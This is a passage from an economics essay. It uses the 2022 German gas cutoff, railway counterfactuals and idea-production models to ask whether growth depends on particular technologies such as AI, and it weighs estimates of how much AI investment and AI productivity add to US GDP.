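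Rüdiger Bachmann, Benjamin Moll and seven co-authors disagreed. In a paper they wrote in ten days and released on 7 March 2022, they predicted that output in the first year would be 1 to 3 per cent lower than if the gas had kept flowing. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called such use of mathematical models "irresponsible" on television.

The two camps differed mostly over how far firms could replace gas. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, illustrate this with the same kind of formula as the electricity example, assuming that gas makes up 1 per cent of costs and that its supply falls by a fifth. If nothing can replace gas, output also falls by a fifth, but if the elasticity of substitution is just 0.05, output falls by only 2.7 per cent.

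Many individual processes have no substitute for gas, so business leaders had some reason to think that nothing could replace it. Nobody can switch a glass furnace to oil overnight. *Rapid Assessment of Economic Vulnerability using Firm-Product-Level Data* (2025) notes that gas is also a raw material of ammonia, so no other fuel can take its place there. But a firm that needs ammonia can buy it from a country that still has gas. Moll and his co-authors argued that a whole economy can therefore replace an input much more easily than any one of its factories can.

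Russia reduced the flow of gas to Germany in June 2022 and stopped it at the end of August. Explosions then destroyed the main pipeline. Over the next winter the missing Russian gas equalled 41 per cent of Germany's normal use. Extra gas from Norway, deliveries by ship and other suppliers replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Households used 17 per cent less gas than usual and industry 26 per cent less, which cut total use by about a fifth and left some gas to store. Germany's GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022 as a whole, but fell by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and was flat for most of 2023.

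The feared chain reaction did not happen. Output fell by almost 20 per cent in the industries that use the most energy, such as chemicals and paper, but only slightly in the rest of industry. BASF made much less ammonia at its main German plant and imported ammonia from its plants abroad, including in the United States. Within months of its chief executive's warning, the company told investors that the German site could keep running on half its usual gas.

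These figures can't confirm the forecast of 1 to 3 per cent, since nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas, but they do rule out the gloomiest forecasts. Moll and colleagues point out that for the cut-off to have cost 12 per cent, the economy would have had to be about to grow by around 12 per cent, which is absurd. They also estimate that favourable weather explains less than 13 per cent of the gas that Germans saved in 2022, so it wasn't the main reason for the savings.

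The German result is weaker evidence for easy substitution than it first appears. In a comment published with the paper, the economist James Hamilton argues that Germany escaped largely because it sent less gas on to its neighbours, who then had to adjust too. He adds that the simple model assumes every worker and machine stays employed, which rules out a recession. GDP also leaves out some of the cost. Germans had to pay far more for imported gas, and in 2022 their real wages fell by more than in any year since records began in 1950.

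Later figures look worse. In *Part of Industrial Base Lost Due to Energy Crisis*, ZEW found that energy-intensive output in the spring of 2025 was almost 20 per cent below its 2022 level, and it thinks the loss may be permanent. bne IntelliNews' *Germany now pays five times more for gas after ditching Russian imports* reports that the whole economy shrank in both 2023 and 2024, with the end of cheap Russian energy cited as a major cause. Official data in Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall* show that energy-intensive output fell by 15.2 per cent and all industrial output by 9.5 per cent between February 2022 and March 2026.

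Those two numbers give a rough idea of how much of the damage was specific to energy. Energy-intensive industries made up about 16 per cent of industrial output, so the rest of industry must have shrunk by about 8 per cent. Energy-intensive industries shrank by 7 points more than that, which comes to about 1 per cent of industrial output. Industry is about a quarter of the economy, so the loss is roughly 0.3 per cent of GDP. The true cost is probably higher, because expensive energy hurts other factories too, but German output had also been flat since 2019, well before the war. A loss of one or two per cent of income still seems a fair estimate, and the loss is lasting.

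Food, rubber and gas were missing inputs in rich economies, not missing inventions. Germany could import ammonia because other countries still had gas. If no country had ever learned to use natural gas, that ammonia would not have been available. The substitutes also already existed. But Germany had a few months to adapt, while a country that never had railways would have had sixty years. We can't tell from these cases which difference matters more, so we can't use the German loss to estimate how much a world without steam or computers would have lost.

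The forecasts made in 2022 are still a reason to be careful with testimony. The people who knew the machinery best made some of the worst ones. Some had a commercial reason to exaggerate, but many described their own factories correctly and assumed that the whole country worked the same way. A merchant in 1890 who swore that he couldn't do business without the railway might have been making the same mistake.

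### Elster's objection

Wartime substitutes already existed, but we can't observe what would have replaced a technology that was never invented. To work that out, we need a theory of how inventions come about. In *Logic and Society* (1978), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that with a weak theory, we can't say what would have replaced the railway. A strong theory would use the knowledge, skills and wants of people in the 1820s to predict what they would build, so it ought to predict the railway, since that is what they built. The historian would then contradict himself by assuming there was no railway while relying on a theory that implies there was one.

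Some of Fogel's remarks are open to this objection. He suggested in his 1964 book that without railways, engineers might have developed motor vehicles sooner. But a country able to build a motor lorry in 1860 would have had the metalworking and most of the engine-building skill that a locomotive needs, so it is hard to think of a theory under which it could build lorries but not trains.

Fogel's main calculation is much safer. It uses boats and wagons that existed and canals that engineers of the time could have dug, so it needs no theory of invention. Any new invention in the world without railways would only have reduced the loss, and Fogel was looking for an upper limit on it. In *Counterfactuals and the new economic history* (1980), the economic historian Stanley Engerman replied that Elster and the historians he criticised disagreed little in principle. Engerman worried that the broad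 philosophical questions would hide what the historians were arguing about.

We can also avoid the contradiction by supposing that something outside the theory removed the railway, such as a law against it. The British Parliament similarly restricted steam vehicles on ordinary roads with an 1865 act that limited them to four miles an hour in the country and required somebody to walk in front. A theory that predicts railways in a free country can also consistently predict what people would do if railways were banned. Wartime evidence then becomes relevant, because a blockade works much like a ban. The drawback is that people under a ban know what they are missing, unlike people who had never thought of a railway.

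Elster wanted an imagined world to be one that could have branched off from the real one at some date. Small changes meet that test easily. The railway could well have come ten years late if a few engineers had died young or a few investors had lost their nerve. The test is much harder to meet for an America with no railways in 1890, because nobody anywhere could have put an engine on rails for sixty years.

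Leunig's example of the Model T is a small change of this kind. But smaller, clearer changes are less useful for judging whether growth needed a particular technology, since nobody thinks growth needed Ford's assembly line.

Elster's objection is most serious for claims that a technology was necessary. Fogel needed only one workable alternative to the railway, but people who make necessity claims have to rule out every alternative, which takes a far stronger theory of invention than anyone has.

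### Losing technologies stop improving

Once one technology wins, engineers and investors mostly stop working on its rivals. Leunig says it is hard to judge what an obsolete technology would have cost to run at much greater volume, particularly long after people stopped improving it. Comparing a technology that has had decades of development with rivals that have had very little makes the rivals look worse than they would have been if the winner had been missing.

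A small yearly improvement makes a large difference over sixty years. Fogel estimated that the long-distance farm trade of 1890 cost $88 million to ship and would have cost $157 million by water. If sixty more years of serious work on boats, canals and warehouses had cut the cost of the water route by an extra 1 per cent a year, the $157 million would have fallen to about $86 million, and the railways' saving on that trade would have vanished. This is only an illustration, since better boats would not have kept the canals from freezing.

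The history of the electric car shows how badly a comparison with existing substitutes can mislead. In 1900 American makers built more electric cars than petrol ones, and more steam cars than either. By the 1920s petrol had won and the electric car had nearly disappeared. An economist estimating in 1960 what people would have driven without petrol engines would have had to start from electric cars almost half a century old, with heavy lead batteries and a short range. Lithium batteries, first sold for camcorders and phones, have since made electric cars serious rivals to petrol cars. The price of these batteries per unit of energy stored fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and the early 2020s.

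But some technologies lose because they have less room to improve. Lithium batteries depended on chemistry that researchers worked out mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, and fifty more years of work on lead batteries might not have led to it. Competition can also make the losing technology improve, as Holmes and Schmitz argued about the docks. Without railways, boats would have had more engineers working on them but less pressure to cut prices.

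Synthetic rubber is one of the few cases where a technology that had lost to a rival was later widely adopted. It had been expensive and little used for a decade, but within three years of the fall of Malaya it supplied most of America's rubber. It kept a large share of the market after the war, when natural rubber was on sale again. A 1940 estimate of natural rubber's value, based on the price of synthetic rubber at the time, would have been far too high.

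## Why do some economists and technologists say that growth will stall without AI?

Fogel had to guess what Americans would have built without railways, but he knew how fast the country had grown with them. Anyone who says that growth will stall without artificial intelligence (AI) has to guess how fast the economy will grow both with it and without it. Some claims are modest and others absolute, and many are mainly about ageing or government debt.

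### From "AI would help" to "nothing else will"

The cautious claims are mostly about ageing. Rees (2026), in *Old workers, young machines*, argues that AI and robots could offset the economic effects of an ageing workforce, though unevenly. These technologies can most easily replace people in industries with younger staff, such as finance, and have less scope to do so in farming and health care, which employ many older workers. Acemoglu (2026), in *The Silver Linings Of an Aging World*, urges countries to invest in technology and adapt their institutions to longer lives. Neither economist says that an ageing country can't grow without AI.

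AI companies don't always claim that growth will stall without AI either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published scenarios in which GDP grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 per cent a year, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). These scenarios cover how much AI might add to growth, but not how fast the economy would grow without it.

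European officials have made stronger claims. Lagarde (2025), in *The transformative power of AI*, called AI Europe's "moment to act", though she accepted that its effect on the whole economy was still barely visible in the data. A week later in Milan, Mario Draghi, her predecessor as head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe "risks a future of stagnation" unless it closes its technology gap (quoted in LaPresse, 2025). AI was his main concern, but he also listed biotechnology, advanced materials and nuclear fusion.

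Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness estimated that if productivity kept growing at its recent rate of about 0.7 per cent a year, the European Union's total output would be no larger in 2050 than now, because far fewer people would be working. Each worker would produce about a fifth more, but output per person would hardly rise. That would count as 25 years of stagnation. But any source of higher productivity would help prevent it, as would later retirement or more immigration, so the projection is not an argument for AI in particular.

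Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has gone furthest. He predicted that the United States would go bankrupt without AI and robots, and said in February 2026 that "nothing else will solve the national debt" (Fortune, 2026). Debt and growth are linked. As Draghi (2025) explained in Milan, interest keeps adding to a government's debt, so if the economy stops growing, the debt eventually becomes unsustainable.

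But Musk's claim fails the usual test, because Congress could also raise taxes or cut spending, though either would be painful. AI might not be enough on its own. In *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?*, Wolfers (2026) calculates that the American economy would have to grow by roughly 6 per cent a year after inflation to make the debt sustainable. He adds that economists would be thrilled if AI raised growth from 2 to 3 per cent, which would still fall well short.

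The best argument that growth needs AI comes from the economics of innovation. Steam, electricity and computers may each have arrived in time to keep American growth from slowing. Charles Jones suggested in a 2025 talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth*, that AI may simply be the next such technology, so that "absent AI growth would slow". Jones called this the pessimistic view of AI, but he thinks AI will probably change the economy profoundly over the next 25 years.

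Growth can slow without stalling. To predict a stall, we need to know how quickly research is becoming harder and whether the number of researchers will keep rising.

### Each researcher achieves less

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research yields less and less per researcher. Its best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

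In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues compared each decade's growth in total factor productivity across the American economy with the amount of research behind it. They measured research as national research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. They found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so growth per unit of research had fallen 41-fold, or by half every 13 years.

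Research may seem to have become harder only because it was spread over more products. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked within single products and firms. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for seeds, and it fell in more than 85 per cent of the companies they studied. But on one measure, cotton research became more productive, and so did cancer research between 1975 and the mid-1980s.

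The American economy grew for eighty years while its researchers became less productive, because the country kept adding more of them. Growth could stall if the country can't keep adding researchers.

### What happens if the number of researchers stops growing

A simple model shows how fast growth would fade. Let *A* be the level of productivity, *R* the number of researchers and *c* a constant. Then

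growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R* × *A*^(−β)

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth indefinitely. If β is 3, every 1 per cent rise in productivity makes research about 3 per cent less effective. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.4 for the whole economy by comparing the annual fall in research productivity, about 5 per cent, with annual TFP growth, about 1.5 per cent. For computer chips β is only 0.2, so ideas there got harder to find mainly because progress was so fast.

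Suppose that β is 3, growth starts at 1 per cent and the number of researchers stays constant. Set *A* at 1 to begin with, and let income per person rise in line with it. The cube of *A* grows three times as fast as *A*, which cancels the *A*^(−3) in the formula, so *A*³ rises by the same 0.03 every year:

*A*³ = 1 + 0.03 × years

After 50 years *A*³ is 2.5, so growth is 1 per cent divided by 2.5, or 0.4 per cent, and income is 36 per cent higher than at the start. Growth slows but never stops. After a thousand years it would be about 0.03 per cent, and income would be just over three times its starting level.

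Now suppose the country permanently doubles its number of researchers. Growth jumps to 2 per cent, but *A*³ also rises twice as fast. After 50 years *A*³ is 4 and growth has fallen to 0.5 per cent. Income is about 17 per cent higher than without the extra researchers. That gap can never exceed 26 per cent, because the cube root of 2 is about 1.26.

The table shows what happens with different numbers of researchers. Income starts at 100.

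| Number of researchers | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Income after 50 years | Income after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 3% a year | 1.00% | 1.00% | 165 | 272 |
| Rises 1% a year | 0.56% | 0.44% | 143 | 183 |
| Doubles at once, then constant | 0.50% | 0.29% | 159 | 191 |
| Constant | 0.40% | 0.25% | 136 | 159 |
| Falls 1% a year | 0.28% | 0.13% | 130 | 143 |

In the model, growth slows unless research keeps expanding. With a constant number of researchers, income is 18 per cent lower after 50 years than if growth had stayed at 1 per cent, and 42 per cent lower after a century. The model implies that this gap keeps widening, whereas nobody could show that the loss from doing without railways would have done so.

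### A shrinking population

In the last row of the table, growth falls to zero. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, pointed out that women in rich countries were having 1.7 children on average, while a stable population needs slightly more than two. In his model, everyone has some chance of coming up with an idea, so a smaller population produces fewer ideas. If the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year and growth starts at 1 per cent, income per person levels off at 60 to 90 per cent above today's. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

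In his model, a small, stable population keeps finding new ideas for ever, though more and more slowly, while a population that shrinks for ever finds only a limited number of them.

This would be true stagnation, but at a much higher income than today's and a long way off. The economist Samuel Kortum, discussing the paper, imagined the last million people on earth and wrote that he was "not sure I care if they’re only 2.7 times richer than us". The relevant population is that of all the countries that produce ideas, which may eventually include the whole world. The United Nations expects world population to keep growing until the 2080s. Even after that, the number of researchers could rise for a while if a larger share of people did research.

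 The figure of 2.7 comes from a more hopeful version of the model, in which ideas don't get harder to find.

### Doubts about the slowdown

Some economists question whether percentage growth is the right measure. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentator accepts that ideas are getting harder to find on Bloom and colleagues' definition, but asks why that definition should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, remarking that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" If income rose by the same number of dollars every year, percentage growth would slow though nobody would be doing worse. But in the worked example the absolute gain also nearly halves, from 1 on an income of 100 to about 0.54 (0.4 per cent of 136) after 50 years.

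The measure of research is also questionable because it includes spending on software, music, books and films. Some companies may also do research mainly to protect their market position. If useful research effort grew only half as fast as measured, β would be about 2 instead of 3.4. With a constant number of researchers, growth would still fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent after 50 years, rather than to 0.4 per cent.

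Recent growth figures don't show whether growth will stall without AI. According to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), the growth rate of American output per hour roughly halved after 2004. The slowdown may be a sign that ideas are running short, but some economists blame the after-effects of the 2008 financial crisis.

### Other ways to get more research

If the model is right, the world needs research input that keeps growing, but it doesn't follow that the input has to be AI. To hold growth at 1 per cent when β is 3, research input must rise by 3 per cent a year, which means doubling about every 23 years. Bloom and colleagues measured a period of faster growth, when research input doubled every 13 years.

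The next table applies both rates to some rough possibilities. They show how much room there is, and are not forecasts.

| Change | Research input multiplied by | Years of 1% growth | Years at the past pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US raises research spending from about 3.5% of GDP to South Korea's 5% | 1.4 | 12 | 7 |
| The EU raises it from about 2.2% to 5% | 2.3 | 27 | 15 |
| Americans of all backgrounds become inventors as often as white men from rich families | 4 | 46 | 26 |
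| The whole world has as many researchers per person as South Korea | 6 | 60 | 34 |

The third row comes from Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, who linked American patents to tax records. They found that children from rich families were far more likely to become inventors than poorer children with the same maths scores. If women, minorities and people from poor families invented as often as white men from rich families, the United States would have about four times as many inventors. This would take a generation or more, and nobody knows whether the new inventors would be as productive as the existing ones.

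The last row is the largest, but it overlaps with the others and depends on poorer countries building universities and laboratories. More money alone might not do much at first, because if there aren't enough trained scientists, a larger budget mostly raises their salaries.

Immigration is harder to fit into the table, because it moves researchers without creating new ones. Shai Bernstein and colleagues found that immigrants made up 16 per cent of American inventors but produced 23 per cent of the country's patents. Many of them would have invented something at home, so the world gains only to the extent that they do better work in America than they would have done elsewhere.

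Better tools might also sustain growth. Computers, microscopes and gene sequencers have all made scientists more productive, but the yield per researcher still halved every 13 years. In 2022, Jones himself proposed raising the birth rate. In his model, a society that does so soon enough returns to steady growth, but one that waits too long may never return to it.

Every option in the table is a one-off increase, though some would take decades. Together they could plausibly keep growth going for a generation or two, so the claim that growth will soon stall without AI looks wrong. Over several centuries the claim is harder to dismiss, since the share of people who do research can't rise for ever.

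### Would AI be any different?

AI could be different because people can make more computers much faster than they can raise and train more scientists. If AI systems could do everything a researcher does, research input could keep growing even if the population shrank. If they could do only part of the work, the result might be another one-time gain.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how large such a gain would be, using the same kind of formula as the electricity example. They assume that a job consists of many tasks, none of which can fully replace another, so the hardest tasks hold back the rest. They call these tasks "weak links". Suppose that machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of costs. Output would then be multiplied by

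(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so if σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent. If machines took over all the work that people do with their minds, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, output would rise by about 19 per cent with their preferred σ of 0.3. At 0.5 it would rise by 50 per cent, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

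The same formula gives a rough estimate for research. If AI did half of research work infinitely well and σ were 0.3, research output would rise by about 35 per cent. That is worth ten years of 1 per cent growth, slightly less than the gain from raising American research spending to South Korea's level. If AI did 95 per cent of the work, research output would rise 3.6-fold, which is worth about 43 years of such growth. If σ were 0.5 instead, the gain would be worth a century. So AI has to keep taking over the remaining tasks to prevent a slowdown permanently.

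Jones and Tonetti also studied automation since 1950, and their result seems at first to support the claim that growth needed one technology. American TFP grew by about 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. They calculate that the country would have lost at least 87 per cent of that growth if nobody had automated any further tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. People got better at their tasks slowly, while machines improved quickly, so most growth came from handing tasks over to machines.

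That figure covers automation of every kind. Removing all automation takes away the computer, the industrial robot and the combine harvester, and anything people might have used instead. Growth may well need some form of automation without needing any particular one. The estimate is also uncertain. The loss ranges from 57 per cent of growth to more than all of it, depending on σ. Jones and Tonetti also relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the advantage of machines over people almost disappears from their results.

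Jones and Tonetti used their model to project future growth at two speeds of automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past seventy years, growth rises only to about 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In both cases, if people always have to do some of the tasks, growth eventually falls back to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people themselves improve.

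These forecasts assume that the population grows by 1 per cent a year, but people who predict stagnation reject that assumption. In the slower case, their formula makes long-run growth proportional to population growth, so growth would fall towards zero if the population stayed constant. It would take fifty years to fall from 2 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. This is much slower than the fall in the simple model, because machines do more and more of the research as well as the production. On these numbers, ordinary automation at its historical pace would nearly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The case for AI then depends on whether other kinds of automation could keep up that pace, which Jones and Tonetti don't try to estimate.

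Many technologists think the weak links will matter much less than economists expect. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to this difference. If the optimists are right, AI could raise growth enormously, but that would not show that growth would have stalled without it.

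## Would the economy be growing today without AI?

Some economists and commentators claim that the American economy would hardly be growing today if companies weren't spending so much on AI. The best-known figure behind this claim comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported his calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4 per cent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. Without that investment, he calculated, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent.

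The technology trade association CCIA has since quoted the 92 per cent to argue against tariffs on the chips that fill data centres. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, a November 2026 note by the investment firm's chief economist, Torsten Slok, credits AI investment with about 1.3 of the roughly 2 percentage points the economy had grown over three quarters. The 1.3 points equal about 1.7 at an annual rate. Kotlikoff (2026), in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, called AI "essentially the only deal driving U.S. economic growth". Some figures are lower, including the one in PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026).

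These figures measure what companies spend on building AI, not what AI does once it is running. Rostow made the same kind of claim about railways when he argued that their heavy demand for iron and coal created the modern iron and coal industries.

### Subtraction is not a counterfactual

Shares of growth can add up to more than 100 per cent, because some kinds of spending shrink while others grow. Consumer spending contributed about 1 percentage point to growth of roughly 1.6 per cent a year in the first half of 2025, or about two-thirds of it. Together with Furman's 92 per cent, that comes to more than 150 per cent, as other kinds of spending, such as housebuilding, shrank. By the same subtraction, the economy would also have hardly grown if consumers had stopped increasing their spending.

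Imports are a bigger problem because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as an import, so GDP doesn't change. Anyone who estimates GDP without the purchase by removing the investment, but still subtracts the import, gets a figure that is $1 million too low.

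*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve economists, adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers. The table gives the results in percentage points of annual growth, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

| Quarter | AI-related spending | Net imports of computers | Contribution to GDP growth |
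|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, so by this measure AI accounted for about a third of growth. Its contribution was a fifth as large in the previous quarter. Soto and colleagues stress that the categories are imperfect because they include ordinary office computers and power lines for factories unrelated to AI.

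Even with imports removed, AI's contribution to growth overstates what the country would have lost without it, because the money and workers would have gone elsewhere. When Furman published his figures in 2025, he said that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and extra growth in other industries might have made up about half of what AI had added. Growth would then have been a little under 1 per cent a year, instead of the 0.1 per cent left after subtracting AI's contribution.

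There are signs that AI has displaced other investment. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Over the past year, construction spending fell by 22 per cent for factories and by 13 per cent for both offices and warehouses. But some of the decline would have happened anyway, because a burst of subsidised factory building was ending and many people now work from home.

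AI spending probably displaces other investment mainly by raising interest rates. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that long-term rates in rich countries had risen by about one percentage point since early 2026. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, attributes the rise partly to borrowing for AI, along with government deficits, and expects it to reduce GDP by a total of 0.6 per cent if it lasts. Fortune (2025) reported that the economist Neil Dutta worried data centres would take builders away from housing. The effect through electricity prices looks small. *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (Kay, Kilian and Taylor, 2026) estimates that data centres will add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to American inflation in 2030.

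### Running the economy again without the data centres

A proper counterfactual has to allow for all of these responses at once. In November 2026 Furman tried this with FRB/US, a model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve's staff have used since 1996. It has 284 equations for the behaviour of households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, about 60 estimated from decades of data.

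Furman measured how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data centres had risen above its 2015–22 trend. The extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that the United States imported 75 per cent of it. In the model, the remaining quarter raises output and employment, and the people who earn the money spend some of it. The economy was already at full employment with inflation above target, so the Federal Reserve sets higher interest rates, which reduce housebuilding and other investment.

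| Scenario | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 |
| Data centres and the stock market boom, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 |
| Data centre spending stays at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 |
| Data centre spending keeps rising by 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 |

The 0.3 per cent is almost exactly the domestic part of the extra spending (a quarter of 1.3 per cent), so the gains from people spending their new earnings and the losses from higher interest rates seem to have roughly cancelled each other out. The stock market doubles the effect because households with valuable shares spend more. Goldman Sachs separately estimated that AI's effect on share prices had added 0.25 per cent of GDP to consumer spending over the past year, close to Furman's figure.

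On this evidence, the economy would still be growing without AI. The 0.6 per cent gain from AI over a little more than two years is about a quarter of a percentage point a year, while the economy is growing by a little over 2 per cent a year. Without that gain, the economy would have reached its current size less than four months later.

Losing the boom suddenly would be worse than never having had it, but not by much in this model. If data centre spending fell back to its trend and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman expects "nothing resembling a recession" from the model. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports a similar estimate of 0.3 points, and says Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment,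 would be hurt more. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute also doubts that AI spending is the only thing keeping the United States out of a recession, but in *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy* he expects that unemployment would be rising without it.

Furman warns that this is only one model. It assumes a bust simply reverses the effects of a boom, but real busts can also bankrupt borrowers and frighten lenders. The calculation also leaves out software, which needs far fewer imports and which Soto and colleagues found to be one of the two largest contributors to growth. But Furman thinks the import share could be higher than 75 per cent, which would make the effect smaller.

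Furman's most important omission is AI's effect on productivity. He counted only the spending, so his simulation would give the same result if the data centres were useless. We also need to know that effect to judge whether growth depends on AI in the way people once thought it depended on railways.

### Little sign of AI in the productivity figures

American output per hour grew by about 1.3 per cent a year between 2013 and 2019 and by 2.4 per cent a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Although ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread. Most firms were still using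 AI lightly or not at all. The economists still think that AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

If AI were already raising productivity much, the industries most exposed to it, such as finance and information, should be pulling away from construction and hotels. Soto and colleagues found that productivity is growing faster in the more exposed industries, but that the gap has been fairly steady over time. Slok finds that revenue per worker and profit margins are rising at the seven largest technology companies and flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500.

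Controlled experiments find that AI makes people faster at particular tasks, but a task is only part of a job. A programmer who spends a quarter of the week writing code, and now writes it 50 per cent faster, saves about 8 per cent of the week. The firm gains even less if the finished code waits for somebody to check it.

Some economists see a larger effect of AI in the data. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his mind in March 2026 after statisticians revised productivity growth upwards, and reported that Furman had come round to the same view. By November Furman was describing the signs of AI's effect as "debatable and not large". An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year would be very hard to see in figures that statisticians often revise by that much. Computers were adding several times more when Solow could not find their effect in the statistics. Carollo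 and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, when both AI systems and firms' use of them were improving quickly.

### A social saving calculated in advance

Since the productivity figures can't yet settle the matter, economists have tried to forecast the gain. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu published the most cautious of the well-known forecasts. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review by the International Center for Law & Economics, explains that he relied on Hulten's theorem and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by less than 0.66 per cent over ten years. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, which criticises him, notes that his complicated model reduces to a simple equation:

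gain in TFP = share of GDP from the tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu started from estimates that AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks by value, and that using it would pay in about 23 per cent of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6 per cent of the economy. In two early experiments, with writers and customer service staff, AI had saved about 27 per cent of labour costs on average. Labour was a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving was about 14.4 per cent:

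0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent

Acemoglu's estimate uses Fogel's social saving method, but before the technology has had its effect. Fogel used the amount of freight people sent after railways had made it cheap, whereas Acemoglu uses the tasks people do now, before AI has made them cheap, so he leaves out the gain from doing more of them.

Acemoglu's equation leaves out the rise in demand for tasks as they become cheaper, which hardly matters when the saving is only 14 per cent. If the price elasticity of demand for these tasks is 1, the true gain is 0.046 × ln(1/0.856), or 0.72 per cent instead of 0.66. But if AI cut the cost of the same tasks by nine-tenths, as spinning machines once did for yarn, the equation would give 4.1 per cent, and correcting for demand would raise that to 10.6 per cent.

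Forecasters disagree mostly about the inputs to the equation. The review names three points of dispute: how many tasks AI can do, how fast firms adopt it, and how much they invest in the changes that make it useful. If AI affected all 20 per cent of the tasks and saved 40 per cent of their cost, the gain would be 8 per cent, twelve times Acemoglu's. His inputs also come from studies of early systems. Soto and colleagues report that the length of software task AI can complete has been doubling every several months, so a share of tasks that looked reasonable in 2024 may soon be too low.

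In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published inputs into the same equation. Their estimates of the extra productivity growth from AI ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a middle estimate of 0.68. In 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. Estimates based on firms' recent investment in software and data are up to 1 point a year for the United States and about 0.3 for Europe.

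| Forecast for the United States | Gain after about ten years | Delay if the gain never came, at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% | 4 months |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% | 9 months |
| Aghion and Bunel, middle estimate | 7% | 3.4 years |
| From investment in software and data | up to 10% | up to 5 years |

Some economists expect larger gains but don't give a number. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) concluded that the effect this decade "could be quite large", and Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes Erik Brynjolfsson on the potential for "massive productivity gains". But even the largest gain in the table is about what Fishlow thought railways were worth to the United States in 1890. If growth of 2 per cent included that gain, losing it would roughly halve growth for a decade but not stop it.

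### What the forecasts leave out

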